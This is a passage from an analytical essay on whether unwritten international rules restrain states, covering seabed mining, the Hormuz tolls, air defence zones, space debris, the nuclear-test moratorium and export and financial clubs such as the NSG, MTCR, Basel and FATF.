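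Whether the United States would be breaking the law is less clear than either side suggests. It can say that it has objected since 1980 to any rule giving an international body control of the seabed. But a persistent objector is supposed to object consistently. In 1970 the United States voted for a UN declaration that called the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and from 1994 to 1998 it took part in the Authority as a provisional member. However, the 1970 declaration was not binding, and American officials never agreed that it prohibited mining before a treaty took effect.

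So far the American dissent has weakened the rule without breaking it. Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) shows how far companies have turned to the American system, and Legal 500 reports that nine were in talks with the administration. The main evidence that the old rule worked was that nobody mined, but mining wasn't profitable then. A better test will come when a ship carries the first commercial load of nodules towards a port. The rule will have survived a serious challenge if treaty members refuse to insure, process or buy the metal. If they compete for it, the Authority's control will be mostly nominal, even though only one large state openly rejected it.

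### Closing a strait

The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, challenged the navigation rules much more violently when they began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. The United States bombed them from March to May 2025 and stopped after they promised, through Omani mediators, to leave American ships alone. In July the Houthis sank two Greek-operated cargo ships within a week. The bombing had secured passage for American ships but left other countries' ships exposed.

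The disruption at Hormuz was far larger. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran effectively closed the strait, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. According to Rai, in *Iran's toll plan for Strait of Hormuz defies UN law, maritime norms*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards opened a corridor in late March for ships they approved, and officials began to discuss tolls, reportedly of up to $2 million per ship. The United States, which like Iran had not ratified the convention, answered that tolls would violate it.

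Iran says it has persistently objected to transit passage, as The Straits Times' *Can Iran legally impose tolls on the Strait of Hormuz?* explains. Its 1982 declaration makes this claim more credible than most, but the argument would not help Iran much, because ships would still have innocent passage. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a coastal state may not forbid innocent passage through an international strait in peacetime. Innocent passage also does not allow a state to charge ships merely for going by.

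Opposition to the tolls came quickly but then weakened. The International Maritime Organization called any toll a "dangerous precedent" (Saul, 2026, *A toll for using Hormuz would be a 'dangerous precedent'*). In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that promised 60 days of free passage and left the strait's later administration to talks between Iran and Oman. The Maritime Executive's *Will Passage Fees be Charged in the Strait of Hormuz?* took this as a sign that Washington did not regard tolls as a core interest. Bloomberg's *Oman Tells Allies Ships Going Through Hormuz May Have to Pay* (2026) reported that Oman officially wanted passage to stay free but privately told European officials that a return to the pre-war position was impossible and that ships might have to pay.

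The memorandum collapsed, and each side blamed the other. In August Iran threatened to fine, detain or confiscate ships that ignored its rules, according to Reuters' *Iran warns vessels violating Hormuz transit rules of fines, detention* (2026). By late November Iran's strait authority had blacklisted 266 vessels, and attackers had struck 17 tankers since the start of the month. The US navy was helping about 32 ships a day cross the strait, which an average of 138 a day had used in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026).

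Those figures understate the traffic because they leave out many ships that crossed without American help. Tankers have switched off their tracking systems to avoid attack, as Reuters' *Iranian strait authority says Sinokor vessels will face legal action* describes, and many hug the Omani coast. Hindustan Times' *Iran expands Strait of Hormuz blacklist to tugboats* reports that cargo on this southern route has at times approached pre-war levels. American escorts and shipowners' evasion have kept a good deal of oil moving, but sailors have died, and captains still cannot exercise a right of passage openly and without fear. The United States has meanwhile blockaded ships linked to Iran. It can try to justify this under the law of war, but the blockade makes it a less convincing champion of free navigation.

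A settlement could still leave the legal rule intact. Turkey collected $227.4 million in 2025 from ships using its straits, and it justifies the charge as payment for lighthouses, buoys and traffic control. If Iran described its fees in the same way, it would accept in principle that it may not sell passage itself, though a $2 million charge would be hard to justify as payment for such services. In another precedent, the maritime powers paid Denmark a lump sum in 1857 to end its toll on ships entering the Baltic. Mohamed (2026), in *Buying Out a Toll, or Paying One*, points out that they worded the deal so that nobody could take the money as recognition of a right to charge.

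## Have unwritten rules held in the air, in orbit and in nuclear testing?

States have mostly kept to informal rules on air defence zones, space debris, anti-satellite missiles and nuclear explosions. Compliance with the first three is weak evidence that informal rules can restrain governments, because few of the states that complied wanted to do anything else. The moratorium on nuclear explosions is better evidence that such rules can restrain governments that would like to act. It has continued despite six North Korean tests, though since 2025 the United States has threatened to end it. Some of these rules are written down, but none is in a treaty in force.

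### Air defence identification zones

An *air defence identification zone* is an area beyond a country's airspace where the country requires aircraft to identify themselves for security reasons. No international law specifically governs such zones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Air Defense Identification Zone (ADIZ)*. The United States set up the first ones in 1950, the year the Korean War began. American airspace then ended three miles from the coast, a distance a bomber flying at 300 miles an hour would have crossed in about 40 seconds.

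The American rules required anyone flying in a zone to file a flight plan. The pilot of a foreign civil aircraft bound for the United States also had to report its position while it was still one to two hours' flying time away (Beckman, 2014).

Lee (2014) reports that as many as 20 states had their own air defence identification zones by 2013. Not all of them had decided independently, since American forces drew the original zones around Japan and South Korea. Airlines had to do almost nothing extra to comply because they filed flight plans anyway, and an airline that ignored a zone risked interception by a fighter. Even American military aircraft on routine flights follow the ordinary reporting procedures for international airspace, according to the University of Groningen's *Law, Conflict and Airspace* (2014).

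The challenge came from China, which copied the practice. On 23 November 2013 it announced an air defence identification zone (ADIZ) in the East China Sea, covering islands that Japan administers and China claims. Beijing said it was following international practice. The next day the state newspaper China Daily published *History of the US' ADIZ* (2013), which traced the idea to the American zones of 1950 and counted more than 20 countries that had adopted it.

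Within days, American, Japanese and South Korean military aircraft flew through the zone without obeying its rules, as Crisis Group's *China's ADIZ and the Implications for North East Asia* (2013) describes. Washington and Tokyo also argued that the zone broke international law. Their best argument was that China demanded flight plans and radio contact from every aircraft crossing the zone, including those not heading for Chinese airspace. CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, considers this demand unlawful. The United States says it applies its own procedures only to aircraft heading for American airspace, yet the flight-plan rule of 1950, read literally, made no exception for aircraft just passing through.

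Legal scholars gave Washington little support. AMTI's *China's ADIZ at One Year* concluded that the zone was not illegal in itself, although its requirements were much broader than other states' recent practice. Beckman and Phan (2014) found that state practice was not uniform or consistent, and that China had as much justification for a zone as anyone else. They suggested that governments stop arguing about whether China could have one and agree on safe procedures for interceptions.

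China had copied an American practice without its limits, as other states had after Truman's proclamation on the continental shelf. The United States could hardly object to China having a zone while keeping its own. It told American airlines it expected them to follow foreign notices to pilots, while Japan asked its airlines not to file flight plans with China. South Korea responded within weeks by enlarging its own zone until it overlapped China's.

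Nobody in this dispute gave up anything substantial. Airlines filed some extra paperwork, and the air forces flew where they had always flown. Declaring a zone also gives a state early warning and a claim to be obeyed, which makes the practice easy to copy. Its spread is therefore very weak evidence that states would copy a rule that takes something away from them.

### Clearing dead satellites out of orbit

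Following debris guidelines does require a sacrifice. In 1995 NASA told its own projects to limit the debris they left in orbit. In 2002 the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, whose members include the American, Russian, Chinese, Indian and European agencies, published similar voluntary guidelines. A UN committee agreed on a shorter version in 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed it. The best-known rule is that a satellite in low orbit should come down within 25 years of the end of its mission, though the UN version doesn't include the 25-year limit.

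Among satellites under 1,000 kilograms that ended their missions in low orbit after 2020, between 86 and 99 per cent, depending on size, were in orbits that met the 25-year limit naturally, according to the European Space Agency's annual compliance figures (ESA, 2026). Thin air at those altitudes drags a dead satellite down without any effort by the owner. Operators of large constellations choose low orbits largely for commercial reasons, so most of this compliance occurs because their interests happen to match the limit.

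The figures for satellites that would not come down by themselves are more informative, because their owners must reserve fuel for disposal that could have kept the satellites in service for more months. Over the past decade, the share of these satellites that complied ranged from 5 to 85 per cent, with a rising trend. Among all satellites heavier than 1,000 kilograms, including those that would come down by themselves, only 57 per cent were due to leave within 25 years.

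Operators now also bring down more of their used rocket stages deliberately. About 10 per cent of re-entering stages came down under control a decade ago, compared with more than 65 per cent now. Controlled re-entry uses fuel, so this is a real change in behaviour. But ESA links part of the improvement to large constellations, and a single company, SpaceX, operates more than half of all working satellites, so its conduct alone can change the averages substantially.

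Compliance is also high in *geostationary orbit*, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Owners are expected to move old satellites out of the way, and in recent years 70 to 90 per cent of these satellites were moved successfully. The move uses a few months' worth of fuel but frees a valuable position that the owner often needs for a replacement.

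The dominant actors have since tightened the rule on their own. The American communications regulator, the FCC, has cut the limit from 25 years to five for satellites it licenses, as Advanced Television's *ESA* reports, and applies it to foreign operators that want to serve American customers. ESA adopted five years for its own projects in 2023, hoping to lead by example, but its own compliance is incomplete. ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* rates 57 per cent of the missions the agency contributes to as highly aligned in its transition to the new approach, in reviews up to January 2026, though many of those missions began before the rules changed.

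A licence can make the guidelines legally binding, which they are not internationally. In 2023 the FCC fined the broadcaster Dish $150,000 for leaving a retired satellite 122 kilometres above the geostationary belt instead of the 300 it had promised. The satellite had run short of fuel. The fine was trivial for Dish, but a company also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator if it needs more licences.

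No government openly rejects the guidelines, but some operators break them by leaving a satellite where it is or by continuing to fly a rocket whose upper stage is known to break up. ESA concludes that compliance is still too low to keep orbits usable in the long run and that the usual target of 90 per cent will have to rise to nearly 100. In the most damaging breach, China deliberately destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in January 2007, although its space agency belonged to the committee whose guidelines advised against doing so.

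### The pledge not to shoot down satellites

The Chinese test produced more than 3,500 pieces of trackable debris, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue*. China used a *direct-ascent* weapon, a missile launched from Earth that hits its target without entering orbit. The United States destroyed a satellite the same way in 2008, as did India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021.

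On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to destructively test direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles and said it wanted to make this an international norm. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) notes that a Russian test five months earlier had created at least 1,500 trackable fragments. The pledge covers only this kind of test, so a government can keep it while developing the missiles, firing them past a satellite instead of into it, or practising attacks with lasers, jammers or other satellites.

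By October 2022 Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined the US pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests. Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests* notes that the United States was the only one of the group that had shown it could destroy a satellite. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* later counted 34 participating countries besides the United States. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling on all states to make the same pledge. It passed by a wide margin, but without support from the three states besides the United States that had destroyed satellites with missiles. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

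The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) observes that it made explicit what had been implicit American policy since 2008. The United States also depends on satellites more than any other country, so it has the most to lose from debris. The other signatories gave up tests they had no plans to carry out. Under the three tests of whether a standard governs, the pledge has not yet been shown to bind its author against its interests, or to bind outsiders.

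No state is publicly known to have carried out another destructive direct-ascent test between the Russian one and the end of 2025. This is a short period, and states had little incentive to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests bring little strategic or military benefit, and a state can learn most of what it needs by aiming at a point in empty space. China has refused to pledge not to carry out such tests, but it stopped destroying satellites after 2007, fifteen years before the pledge existed.

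There is some evidence of an older, weaker rule against leaving long-lasting debris. India hit its target at an altitude of about 280 kilometres, where most fragments soon fall back, and told other governments that it had chosen the height for that reason, which implied that there was a rule. Russia struck at about 480 kilometres, high enough to endanger the crew of the International Space Station, including Russian cosmonauts. Debris from that test caused a peak in re-entries in 2022 that has since faded, according to ESA (2025). The rule may have influenced the altitude India chose, but it did not stop either government from testing.

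### How the nuclear powers stopped testing

Eight states carried out about 2,050 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017. The United States conducted 1,030, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45, according to *Good news* (Lendon, 2026).

The two states that had tested most stopped first. The last Soviet test was on 24 October 1990 in the Arctic, and President Gorbachev declared a moratorium a year later. The last American test was on 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month pause, which President Clinton extended. Britain used the American test site in Nevada, so it had to stop too.

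France and China were less willing. France had suspended its tests in 1992, but President Chirac resumed them in September 1995, and protesters around the world boycotted French goods. France ended the series in January 1996 after six explosions, although it had announced up to eight. China tested throughout the negotiations on a ban and set off its last explosion on 29 July 1996. Both governments evidently saw value in more tests and hurried to finish them before a ban arrived. As far as anyone has been able to confirm, neither has tested since.

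The ban they expected was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996. It has 188 signatures but has never entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and nine of them have not. Those nine include the United States, China and, since 2023, Russia. The ban is therefore something between a treaty and an informal standard, since states negotiated a full text, as the superpowers had with SALT II, and have followed its main rule for thirty years without the treaty taking effect. Many lawyers think a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, but India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed.

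Stopping nuclear tests was a much bigger sacrifice for some countries than for others. American laboratories had data from a thousand explosions and good computers, so they could maintain their warheads with simulations and small experiments that fall short of a chain reaction. Government experts have regularly confirmed since 1996 that the United States has no technical need to test, according to TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures*. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and get a chance to catch up. The moratorium therefore preserves an American lead, so American compliance is weak evidence of restraint. China gave up more, since it had conducted less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States when it stopped.

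India is probably the clearest case of restraint by a state outside the treaty, because it had the means and a plausible motive to resume testing but did not. It tested in May 1998, Pakistan followed within weeks, and both then declared moratoria that they have kept. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped prepare the Indian tests, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb had failed to work properly and called for more tests. The government disputed his account and did not test. The norm was not its only reason for restraint, since a test would also have endangered the exemption from nuclear export controls that India had won the year before.

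### North Korea and the explosions nobody can hear

North Korea openly challenged the moratorium with six tests from 2006 to 2017. The UN Security Council, including Russia and China, responded with sanctions, but these did not stop the programme. The standard therefore failed to restrain the one government that was determined to break it, but no other state took the tests as permission for its own. North Korea's last test was on 3 September 2017, and in January 2026 the worldwide pause in testing became the longest since the first nuclear test in 1945.

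The treaty's monitoring network detected all six tests, although it operates only provisionally because the treaty isn't in force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the network as more effective than the treaty's negotiators expected. Inspectors would gain the right to inspect a suspicious site at short notice only once the treaty took effect. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, says it can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is roughly a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

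Smaller explosions, or larger ones in a big underground cavity that muffles the shock, might never be detected, so fear of being caught does little to deter them. The United States accused Russia of low-yield tests in 2024 and China in 2026. The charge against China rests on a seismic event of magnitude 2.75, recorded in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020. The American official Christopher Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China called the allegation "outright lies". Floyd's organisation found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw no unusual activity in satellite images of the alleged test site.

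Outside experts cannot settle the matter with the data they have. The United States has been trying to improve detection methods. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear blast, so that analysts could learn to recognise one.

If China did test in 2020, the moratorium has restrained it less than the public record suggests. The moratorium would still have had some effect, because a state that hides its tests must keep them small, and very small explosions are of limited use for developing new kinds of warhead.

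### Threats to resume testing

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty. It said it was matching the United States, which had never ratified, and promised not to test unless the United States did so first. The withdrawal did not change Russia's known conduct, another sign that something other than the treaty's legal status had kept it from testing.

A more serious challenge came on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that a different department is responsible for warhead tests and that it was unclear whether he meant exploding warheads or testing missiles. A week later President Putin ordered preparations for Russian tests. By mid-November the US administration had not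 specified whether it would conduct explosive tests. In February 2026 Yeaw said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield explosions to match those it attributed to China and Russia, but he gave no date.

Other governments defended the rule. In October a Chinese envoy told the UN that the consensus against nuclear tests "cannot be challenged", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). In November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov urged all nuclear states to respect their voluntary moratoria, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026). He added that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would respond proportionately to any test.

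Even when the United States threatened to test, it accused others of cheating rather than claiming that states are free to test whenever they like, which partly confirms the rule. But such an accusation can end a moratorium as effectively as open defiance, especially when nobody can prove or disprove it. A public American explosion would probably prompt a Russian one and give India, Pakistan and China an excuse to test as well.

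Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Chinese and American officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss the allegations. The association has proposed voluntary technical measures at the former test sites to show that nobody is conducting small explosions, an idea it first raised in 2005. These measures would address the weakest part of the moratorium without waiting for the treaty, but governments would have to let outsiders close to secret weapons work.

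### Warhead limits after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep the caps for another year if the United States did the same, and Trump called this a good idea.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Just after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In August, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ*, said the two sides had agreed in February to observe the limits for at least that long. A longer Kommersant article, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, said there was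 no informal understanding and Washington had shown no interest in one. The account that there was no deal seems more likely, since the Kremlin also said its offer had gone unanswered. If there was a private deal, it never became declared American policy.

The only remaining commitment was a one-sided Russian promise to stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In August, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told Kommersant he knew of no sign that the United States had exceeded them, though it was preparing to expand its forces in the coming years. Russia's promise is much less than the mutual restraint the two governments managed under SALT II.

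Six months without a breach is poor evidence of restraint. Putting more warheads on missiles and submarines takes months or years, so a government that had decided in February to exceed the caps might still have been under them in August. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach, because satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases in 2020, and Russia stopped sharing data about its forces in 2023.

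The main American objection was that the old limits did not cover China's build-up. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no limits on weapons. Trump said China had offered to stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

Some of the older US-Russian arrangements for avoiding accidental war continue, including advance notice of missile launches. Drawing on Lewis's work, ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* raises the possibility of a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each for the United States, Russia and China. China might accept the cap because it would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded all its launchers. For the same reason, the cap would restrain only the United States and Russia until China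 built many more launchers.

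## Can a club that controls an input or a market bind outsiders?

A small group of states can often get outsiders to follow a rule they never agreed to if the outsiders need something only the group can offer. Exporters of nuclear and missile technology have tried this since the 1970s and bank regulators since the 1980s, both without a treaty. The financial clubs have changed the laws of far more countries than the export clubs have, though much of that change was superficial. Members of all these clubs have at times bent the rules they ask others to follow.

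### How access turns into obedience

The club's members agree on a rule among themselves, usually in a non-binding text. Each government then writes the rule into its own law, and its officials refuse an export or banking licence to anyone who doesn't meet it. Outsiders must decide whether access is worth complying for, as shipowners did when ports began to require ballast tanks, and they can comply without thinking the rule is fair.

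A club that controls an input can bind outsiders only if there are few suppliers, buyers have no close substitute, and no member undercuts the others. Suppose access to the club's goods is worth 10 a year to an outsider and obeying the rule costs it 3 a year, leaving a gain of 7. The outsider could instead spend 20 once to build a substitute worth 8 a year, which is only 1 a year more than it gains by complying. Ignoring interest, the substitute would take 20 years to pay for itself, so the outsider will probably comply. If obeying cost 6 a year, the substitute would pay for itself in five years, and if the club refused to sell at all, in two and a half. Outsiders therefore have much less reason to build a substitute when the club offers access on conditions than when it refuses access.

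If one member quietly sells without conditions, the outsider gets the full 10 without complying or building anything. The members therefore have to restrain themselves too, because each can win orders by being more lenient than the rest. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes how buyers exploit this. A buyer that plays four suppliers off against each other can choose among 210 combinations if there are ten possible suppliers, but only five if there are five.

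### The nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with the help of a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required exporters to sell nuclear equipment only under *safeguards*, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It did not cover technology such as designs, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it. American officials feared that other exporters would ignore stricter rules if France undercut them, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

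Kissinger, then secretary of state, persuaded France to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group by promising that it would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in private. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union met in London in April 1975 and settled their guidelines that November. In return for joining, France got a veto over anything stricter. Canada wanted the group to supply only countries that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, a condition known as *full-scope safeguards*. France refused, and the group did not adopt the condition until 1992.

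Instead of signing an agreement, each founding government of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sent the IAEA a letter saying that it would act on the attached principles when it considered exports. The attachments were identical, as the circular that the IAEA published in 1978 shows. When a company applies for an export licence, officials in its own country apply the guidelines by checking the product against a common list and requiring assurances from the buyer's government. The group itself never approves or blocks a sale. Its main protection against undercutting is the notices that members send when they refuse licences for *dual-use* equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. According to the group, the other members consult the one that refused before they approve the same sale.

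The group now has 48 participating governments, and outsiders can adopt the guidelines without joining. Since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has also required every state to control such exports, so compliance after that date is weaker evidence that the informal rule works on its own.

France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, to South Korea in 1976, and abandoned a similar sale to Pakistan in 1978. South Korea shelved its weapons programme. These are the best early examples of delay, but the group had left existing deals to talks between the governments concerned, so American pressure probably contributed more than the guidelines did.

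Pakistan switched to enriching uranium in centrifuges. In 1978–79 British officials discovered that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was trying to buy electrical inverters to run the machines. These were dual-use equipment, which the group's common list left out. The group could not respond because it had stopped meeting in 1978, after its members fell out over full-scope safeguards. It resumed regular meetings in 1991, after the Gulf War exposed the size of Iraq's nuclear programme, and adopted a dual-use list in 1992.

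### An exemption for India

India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, so it could not meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition of full-scope safeguards. On 6 September 2008 the group agreed to let its members supply India anyway. According to NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India offered in return to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards, refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology, and align its export controls with the group's. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008) welcomed the end of "the technology denial regime".

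The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived their main condition for India, whose nuclear test had led them to form the group. They did so largely because the United States wanted India as a strategic partner and pressed the others to agree. The deal succeeded in one respect, since a capable outsider accepted export rules it had no part in writing. But it also suggested that an important enough state could get better terms. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan, which could not meet the condition either. China argued that a deal made before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. The United States disagreed but was poorly placed to insist on the rule.

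The consensus rule has since worked against India. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported that the group failed to decide on India's application to join that year. After India passed a new nuclear law in 2025, EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* still described China as the main obstacle.

### Missiles

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987, on the initiative of the United States. It is an informal political understanding that creates no legal obligations, according to the MTCR. Members restrict exports that would help others build missiles able to carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres, and they are supposed to refuse nearly all sales of such missiles in complete form. The regime now has 35 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology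 Control Regime*.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's clearest success was helping to end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing with help from European companies. The partners gave it up in the early 1990s, after suppliers had withdrawn and the United States had pressed Argentina, which also had a new government and little money.

Sellers outside the club were a bigger problem. The United States sanctioned China in May 1991 for selling M-11 missile parts to Pakistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Chronology*, and North Korea sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, concluded that export controls had little effect on suppliers such as China, North Korea and Russia, although they might slow programmes or make them more expensive. Russia had been a member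 since 1995, so the controls could have little effect even on a supplier inside the club.

The United States has also loosened the rule on its own. The limits covered large drones, and China, which had never joined, was selling armed drones to American partners in the Middle East. After failing to persuade the other members to change the rule, the United States announced in July 2020 that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive. This roughly fits the undercutting problem, except that the seller that prompted the change was outside the club.

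### Bank capital

A bank's *capital* is the part of its funding that absorbs losses, mainly shareholders' money. More capital makes a bank safer but usually makes lending more expensive, so a country that raises its requirement alone puts its banks at a disadvantage. American regulators faced this problem in the 1980s, when Congress wanted stronger banks but Japanese competitors had much less capital. In January 1987 the American and British authorities proposed a common standard. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, and Japan joined the negotiations soon afterwards.

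In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries, released the standard to banks. Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their *risk-weighted assets* by the end of 1992. An ordinary company loan counted in full and most home loans counted at half, so a bank needed 8 of capital for every 100 of company loans and 4 for every 100 of those home loans. Virtually all countries with active international banks eventually introduced the standard, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. More than 100 jurisdictions implemented its successor, Basel II, after 2004, according to the handbook chapter *International banking regulation*.

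Governments could easily announce that they had adopted a standard, but it was hard to verify that they had. In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter studied East Asian countries that adopted international financial standards after the crisis of 1997. He called much of what he found *mock compliance*, because governments passed the rules and then let supervisors and banks apply them loosely. Japan, which had helped write the 1988 standard, had similar trouble. In 2003 the main bank of the Resona group reported a capital ratio of only about 2 per cent, half the minimum for a Japanese bank without foreign branches, after its auditors let it count less of its expected future tax savings as capital.

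The Basel Committee's European members did not always comply either. In December 2014 the committee's reviewers rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with the newer Basel III standard, partly because they were too lenient on loans to small businesses. European banks kept their access to foreign markets. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the Basel rules on trading risk until 2027, because the United States had not yet adopted them and European banks might have lost business.

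### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries, writes recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under these, for example, banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Experts from other countries visit and assess whether a government has the right laws and applies them. A country with serious gaps goes on the *grey list* if it promises to close them. If it will not cooperate, it goes on the *black list*, and the FATF asks other governments to take measures against it.

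Grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) takes effect through foreign banks, although it does not itself restrict any transaction. These banks face fines at home for handling dirty money, so they check payments from listed countries more carefully or drop the customers altogether. The FATF is unusual among informal bodies because private companies do most of its enforcement at their own expense.

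*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, uses data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It estimates that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP when a country went on the gray list. A fall lasting a single quarter would equal about 1.9 per cent of a year's output. The paper's charts show inflows dropping sharply and then recovering.

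Weak financial controls may deter investors even without a list, so the effect of listing is hard to isolate. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate that effect from adjustments that banks had already made during the evaluation. They found a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, only 40 to 70 per cent of which reversed after a country left the list. Their estimate is probably the better guide to the effect of listing, but the total cost of poor reviews could be higher. Some earlier studies found little or no effect.

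The threat of being listed may also push countries to comply before they are listed. La Trobe University (2024) found that businesses and civil society groups in some countries used the prospect of economic harm to press their governments to comply.

Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results do not measure money laundering, so the results do not show whether the new laws reduce crime. They also cite an argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that listing can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Reviewers can read a statute more easily than they can check whether a bank knows who its customers are.

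The FATF has sometimes disciplined its own members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria, a founding member, over anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. It kept Turkey, another member, on the grey list from 2021 to 2024. No G7 country has been on the list, despite well-known gaps such as the anonymous shell companies that American states allowed for decades.

### Does a club need every great power, or only one market?

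In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that common rules work only when the great powers agree on them. He defined great powers as governments with large home markets, which at the time were the United States and the European Union. Such a government gains little by switching to foreign rules, while anyone who wants to sell in its market has reason to adopt its rules. If the great powers agree and smaller states object, Drezner expects the powers to write *club standards* in a small body and press them on the rest. If the great powers disagree, each recruits followers for a *rival standard*, as the United States and Europe did over genetically modified food. If they disagree and smaller states object to both positions, they produce a *sham standard*, which governments endorse but nobody enforces.

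The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that one market can be enough to bind outsiders, because companies apply EU rules worldwide even where no other government requires it. For this to happen, the EU must have a large market, capable regulators and strict rules. It must also regulate something that can't move elsewhere, such as consumers, and following one rule everywhere must be cheaper for companies than running two versions. Apple opposed an EU law requiring a common charging port, but from 2023 it put that port on new iPhones worldwide. When another EU law required it to allow rival app stores in 2024, it at first did so only in the EU, because software is easy to vary by country.

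Drezner's account fits the financial clubs well. The American and British authorities agreed on bank capital, brought in Japan, and relied on access to their markets to get other countries to follow. Bradford's account explains why the United States did not act alone on capital, since lending can move to another country much more easily than consumers can. On money laundering it could act alone, because banks everywhere need accounts in dollars. In 2005 the US Treasury named a small bank in Macau, Banco Delta Asia, as a money-laundering concern over its North Korean business. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and banks in other countries began dropping North Korean customers to protect their own access.

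Neither account fits the export clubs as neatly. In 1975 France's home market was much smaller than America's, but the Americans needed its consent because it could sell reprocessing plants. The relevant measure was its share of supply. A large buyer can set terms alone because a seller it turns away loses that market whatever other buyers do. A large supplier that refuses a sale achieves little if one capable rival agrees to sell. Clubs that control an input therefore need nearly every supplier to join, while a club that controls a market can work even if some buyers stay out.

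### Does denial create its own substitutes?

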